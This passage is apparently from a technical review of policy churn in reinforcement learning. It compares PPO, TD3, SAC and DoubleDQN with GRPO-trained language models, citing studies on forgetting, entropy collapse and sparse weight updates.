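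Tang and Berseth found clear policy churn in PPO on simulated robot tasks. In tests with twelve seeds per task, CHAIN, their penalty on churn, reduced churn and raised returns in most tasks, though in two of the four tasks they examined more closely, returns were only comparable to those of PPO without it.

TD3 and SAC also churned, but less than DoubleDQN relative to the scale of their outputs. Tang and Berseth attribute this to their separate policy and value networks, and possibly to the smoother dynamics of the robot tasks. The comparison is rough, because they measured the distance between actions for TD3, the divergence between probability distributions for SAC, and the share of greedy actions that changed for DoubleDQN. In both TD3 and SAC, penalizing policy churn often improved returns, whereas penalizing value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suspect this is because the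 policy acts on the environment directly, while the target networks already limit value churn.

### Larger networks

Tang and Berseth also made PPO's networks 2 to 16 times wider or deeper than the standard two layers of 256 units. Policy churn increased with network size, and performance fell sharply at the usual learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by the square root of the scaling factor made this drop smaller. The table shows returns with this adjustment after 10 million steps, averaged over six seeds.

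| Agent | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard size | 2,238 | 1,620 | 3,317 |
| PPO, 4 times wider | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
| PPO with CHAIN, 4 times wider | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |

With suitable step sizes, a larger network can thus learn better despite its churn, and better still when researchers suppress some of that churn. Extrapolating from these networks to language models would be a mistake, because language models are thousands of times larger, start reinforcement learning after extensive pretraining, and take much smaller steps. PPO's learning rate here was 3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ in typical language-model training.

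### Impaired learning in PPO

The evidence for lasting damage carries over to policy-gradient agents more clearly than the evidence about churn rates. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a small grid world. Training had ten rounds, and in one condition each new round replaced the previous 100 levels with 100 new ones from the same distribution. Agents that kept their networks got worse from round to round, while agents that started each round with a new network did better. Earlier training hindered later learning even though the task had not changed.

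This loss had no significant linear relationship with the size of the weight changes between updates, but it did with the overall size of the weights. Small changes may therefore offer little protection if they accumulate. Resetting only the last layer, which had helped the value-based agent SPR, failed in all three of the grid-world conditions that Juliani and Ash tested.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

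For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO without a value network. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program scores them, for example by checking the final answer. GRPO then computes each response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

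In GRPO, if two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, and the updates use PPO's clipping. GRPO learns no Q-values, so it does no bootstrapping and has no value estimates that could diverge.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a single update changes a language model's outputs on prompts outside the batch, although one may exist. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by saving two consecutive versions of a model, running both on the same held-out texts, and calculating W for every next token. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) already uses a related measure, the rate at which successive policies change their actions, and notes that it takes little computation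 because it only requires forward passes.

The available evidence mostly concerns texts from the training batch. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a test that compares the current model's probabilities with those of the slightly older model that wrote a response. At each position, the test accepts tokens at an average rate of 1/M, where M is the largest factor by which any token has become more likely. W is therefore at most 1 − 1/M, so an acceptance rate of 90% would mean that no more than 10% of the probability had moved. This bound is approximate because they calculated M only over the older model's most probable tokens. Most tokens passed the test, though fewer did when the model used a search tool.

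Small changes in token probabilities can compound over a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. The model might still reach the same answer in different words, much as an agent can take different routes to the same goal.

Several experiments show that the policy moves noticeably over tens of updates:

- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) made 32 successive updates on one batch of responses with a model of about a billion weights. Treating the data as current reduced final accuracy on math problems from 52.6% to between 48% and 49%. With PPO-style clipping, accuracy was 52% to 54%.
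- *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reused responses for many updates. A growing share of tokens left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping suppressed more and more of the learning signal.
- *TROLL* (2025) increased the number of updates between rounds of data collection up to eightfold. Performance with clipping got worse at each doubling, but stayed stable with a method that directly constrains the difference between the old and new policies.

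The last result fits Tang and Berseth's argument that clipping does not reliably keep a policy close to its predecessor. But in all three experiments, the policy also changes through intended learning on the batch, so none of them isolates churn.

*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) comes closest to measuring unintended change. It examined the probabilities a model assigns to its prompts, as if it had to write them. Reinforcement learning rewards only the responses. When training limited how far the responses could move from the starting model, their divergence from it stayed almost flat, but the divergence for prompts kept rising throughout training. Constraining one set of outputs evidently leaves others free to drift. However, the paper measured cumulative change rather than change per update, and a model rarely has to write its users' prompts.

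### Answers that come and go

Comparisons between checkpoints show that language models do not reliably keep what they learned early. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 4,000 math problems and saved eight checkpoints per run. They tested each checkpoint with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The 7-billion-weight general model answered 73.8% of the questions in the MATH-500 benchmark correctly at the end of training, but 89.6% were answered correctly by at least one checkpoint. The final model therefore got 15.8% of the questions wrong that it had solved earlier in training. Many answers switched back and forth between correct and incorrect.

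This resembles the changes in DQN's greedy actions. Greedy decoding probably exaggerates it, since one changed token can redirect the rest of a solution. Guessing also contributes. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the model missed 40.9% of the questions at the end despite having solved them earlier. With four options per question, eight independent guesses would include at least one correct answer 90% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) produced similar losses, so the cause may not be specific to reinforcement learning.

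Training looks much steadier when measured by probabilities instead of answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that successive checkpoints gave each token in a fixed set of texts written by the starting model. They fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability over training, which typically accounted for about 80% of the variation (an R² of 0.8). Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

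The weights also moved almost linearly in reinforcement learning, with R² near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 in supervised fine-tuning. A random walk without drift would average about 0.44, so the trend in reinforcement learning is probably real. Churn can still occur alongside a clear trend. If a token's log-probability rises by 0.001 per update and fluctuates around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.05, the R² over 300 updates is still about 0.75. The fluctuations would be fifty times larger than the drift per update and could repeatedly reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

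Wang and colleagues attribute the steady drift to noise in the reward. GRPO often rewards bad steps in successful solutions and penalizes good steps in failed ones. Over many samples, these errors largely cancel, and only frequent patterns of success have a consistent effect. When the researchers added noise to supervised fine-tuning, the weights' median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. In DQN, noise seems to keep the greedy action switching. The two findings are compatible because noise can change the ranking of close alternatives from one update to the next and still average out over hundreds of updates.

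Early training can also predict later training. Wang and colleagues extended the line from a model's weights at step 0 through its weights at step 300, and performance on a difficult math test kept improving until the line reached about step 900. This supports Hebbar and Hubinger's suggestion that developers can learn something about a finished model by checking it partway through training. But it is not evidence that the first 300 steps determined the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the direction of drift comes from the starting model's successful responses, so runs with different early batches would move in much the same direction, which is the opposite of strong path dependence. To test this, researchers could copy a model at several points, continue training the copies on different data and compare the results.

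### Small weight changes

Reinforcement learning leaves many of a language model's weights unchanged. According to Wang and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that updates were largely confined to about 20% of the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter method and found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. For recent models, the unchanged share was lower than earlier work had suggested.

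Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers often run models in BF16, a compact number format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 40 updates of a millionth each in the same direction. Meanwhile, a more precise copy of the weight accumulates these small changes.

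*AuroraRL* (2026) compared consecutive versions of an 8-billion-weight model and found that only 1.27% of the weights that had received an update changed after rounding. This makes very large changes in output after a single update less plausible but does not rule them out. If nearly every weight received an update, 1.27% would still be about 100 million weights, roughly 60 times the number in DoubleDQN's entire network. Unchanged weights are also weak evidence that a behavior survives, because changes in other weights can alter it.

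### Loss of variety

Language models may also fall into data traps as their outputs become less varied. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it favors a few. *BAPO* (2025) found that entropy fell rapidly when GRPO trained on older responses, and that it fell faster the older the responses were. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), making two or four updates per batch instead of one amplified the changes in entropy and raised training rewards, but improved average test scores by less than one percentage point.

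Low entropy should reduce churn, because the same small change in scores moves less probability when one token is strongly favored. It also makes alternatives rare. If a model takes a certain approach in one response out of a thousand, a group of eight responses will include it less than 1% of the time. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Still, falling entropy does not show that early habits are becoming dominant, since the model may be concentrating probability on something it learned late.

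### Which causes carry over

The table compares the likely causes of churn in the three kinds of system, along with two features that should limit it.

| | DQN | PPO | Language model with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear network with shared weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Noisy updates | yes | yes | yes |
| Takes the maximum over close scores | yes | only if run greedily | only if run greedily |
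| Bootstrapping | yes | in its value estimates | no |
| Limit on policy changes | no | clipping, for sampled actions | clipping, for sampled tokens |
| Starts from a trained model | no | usually not | yes |

PPO and language models both have the two ingredients that Schaul and colleagues consider necessary for churn, so some churn is likely in both. But neither takes a maximum over action values as DQN does, so there is no reason to expect churn at DQN's rate, and the measurements in PPO and IMPALA cannot be used to estimate a rate for language models. Premise 5 is therefore plausible as a claim that churn occurs outside DQN, but unsupported as a claim about how much occurs.

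The last row raises another problem for the premise. A language model acquires most of its behavior in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, so even a high churn rate during reinforcement learning would mainly concern what the model learns in that stage. Whether habits and goals from pretraining survive is a separate question, closer to Brown and Young's experiments, in which PPO agents kept parts of their first goal through a complete second stage of training.
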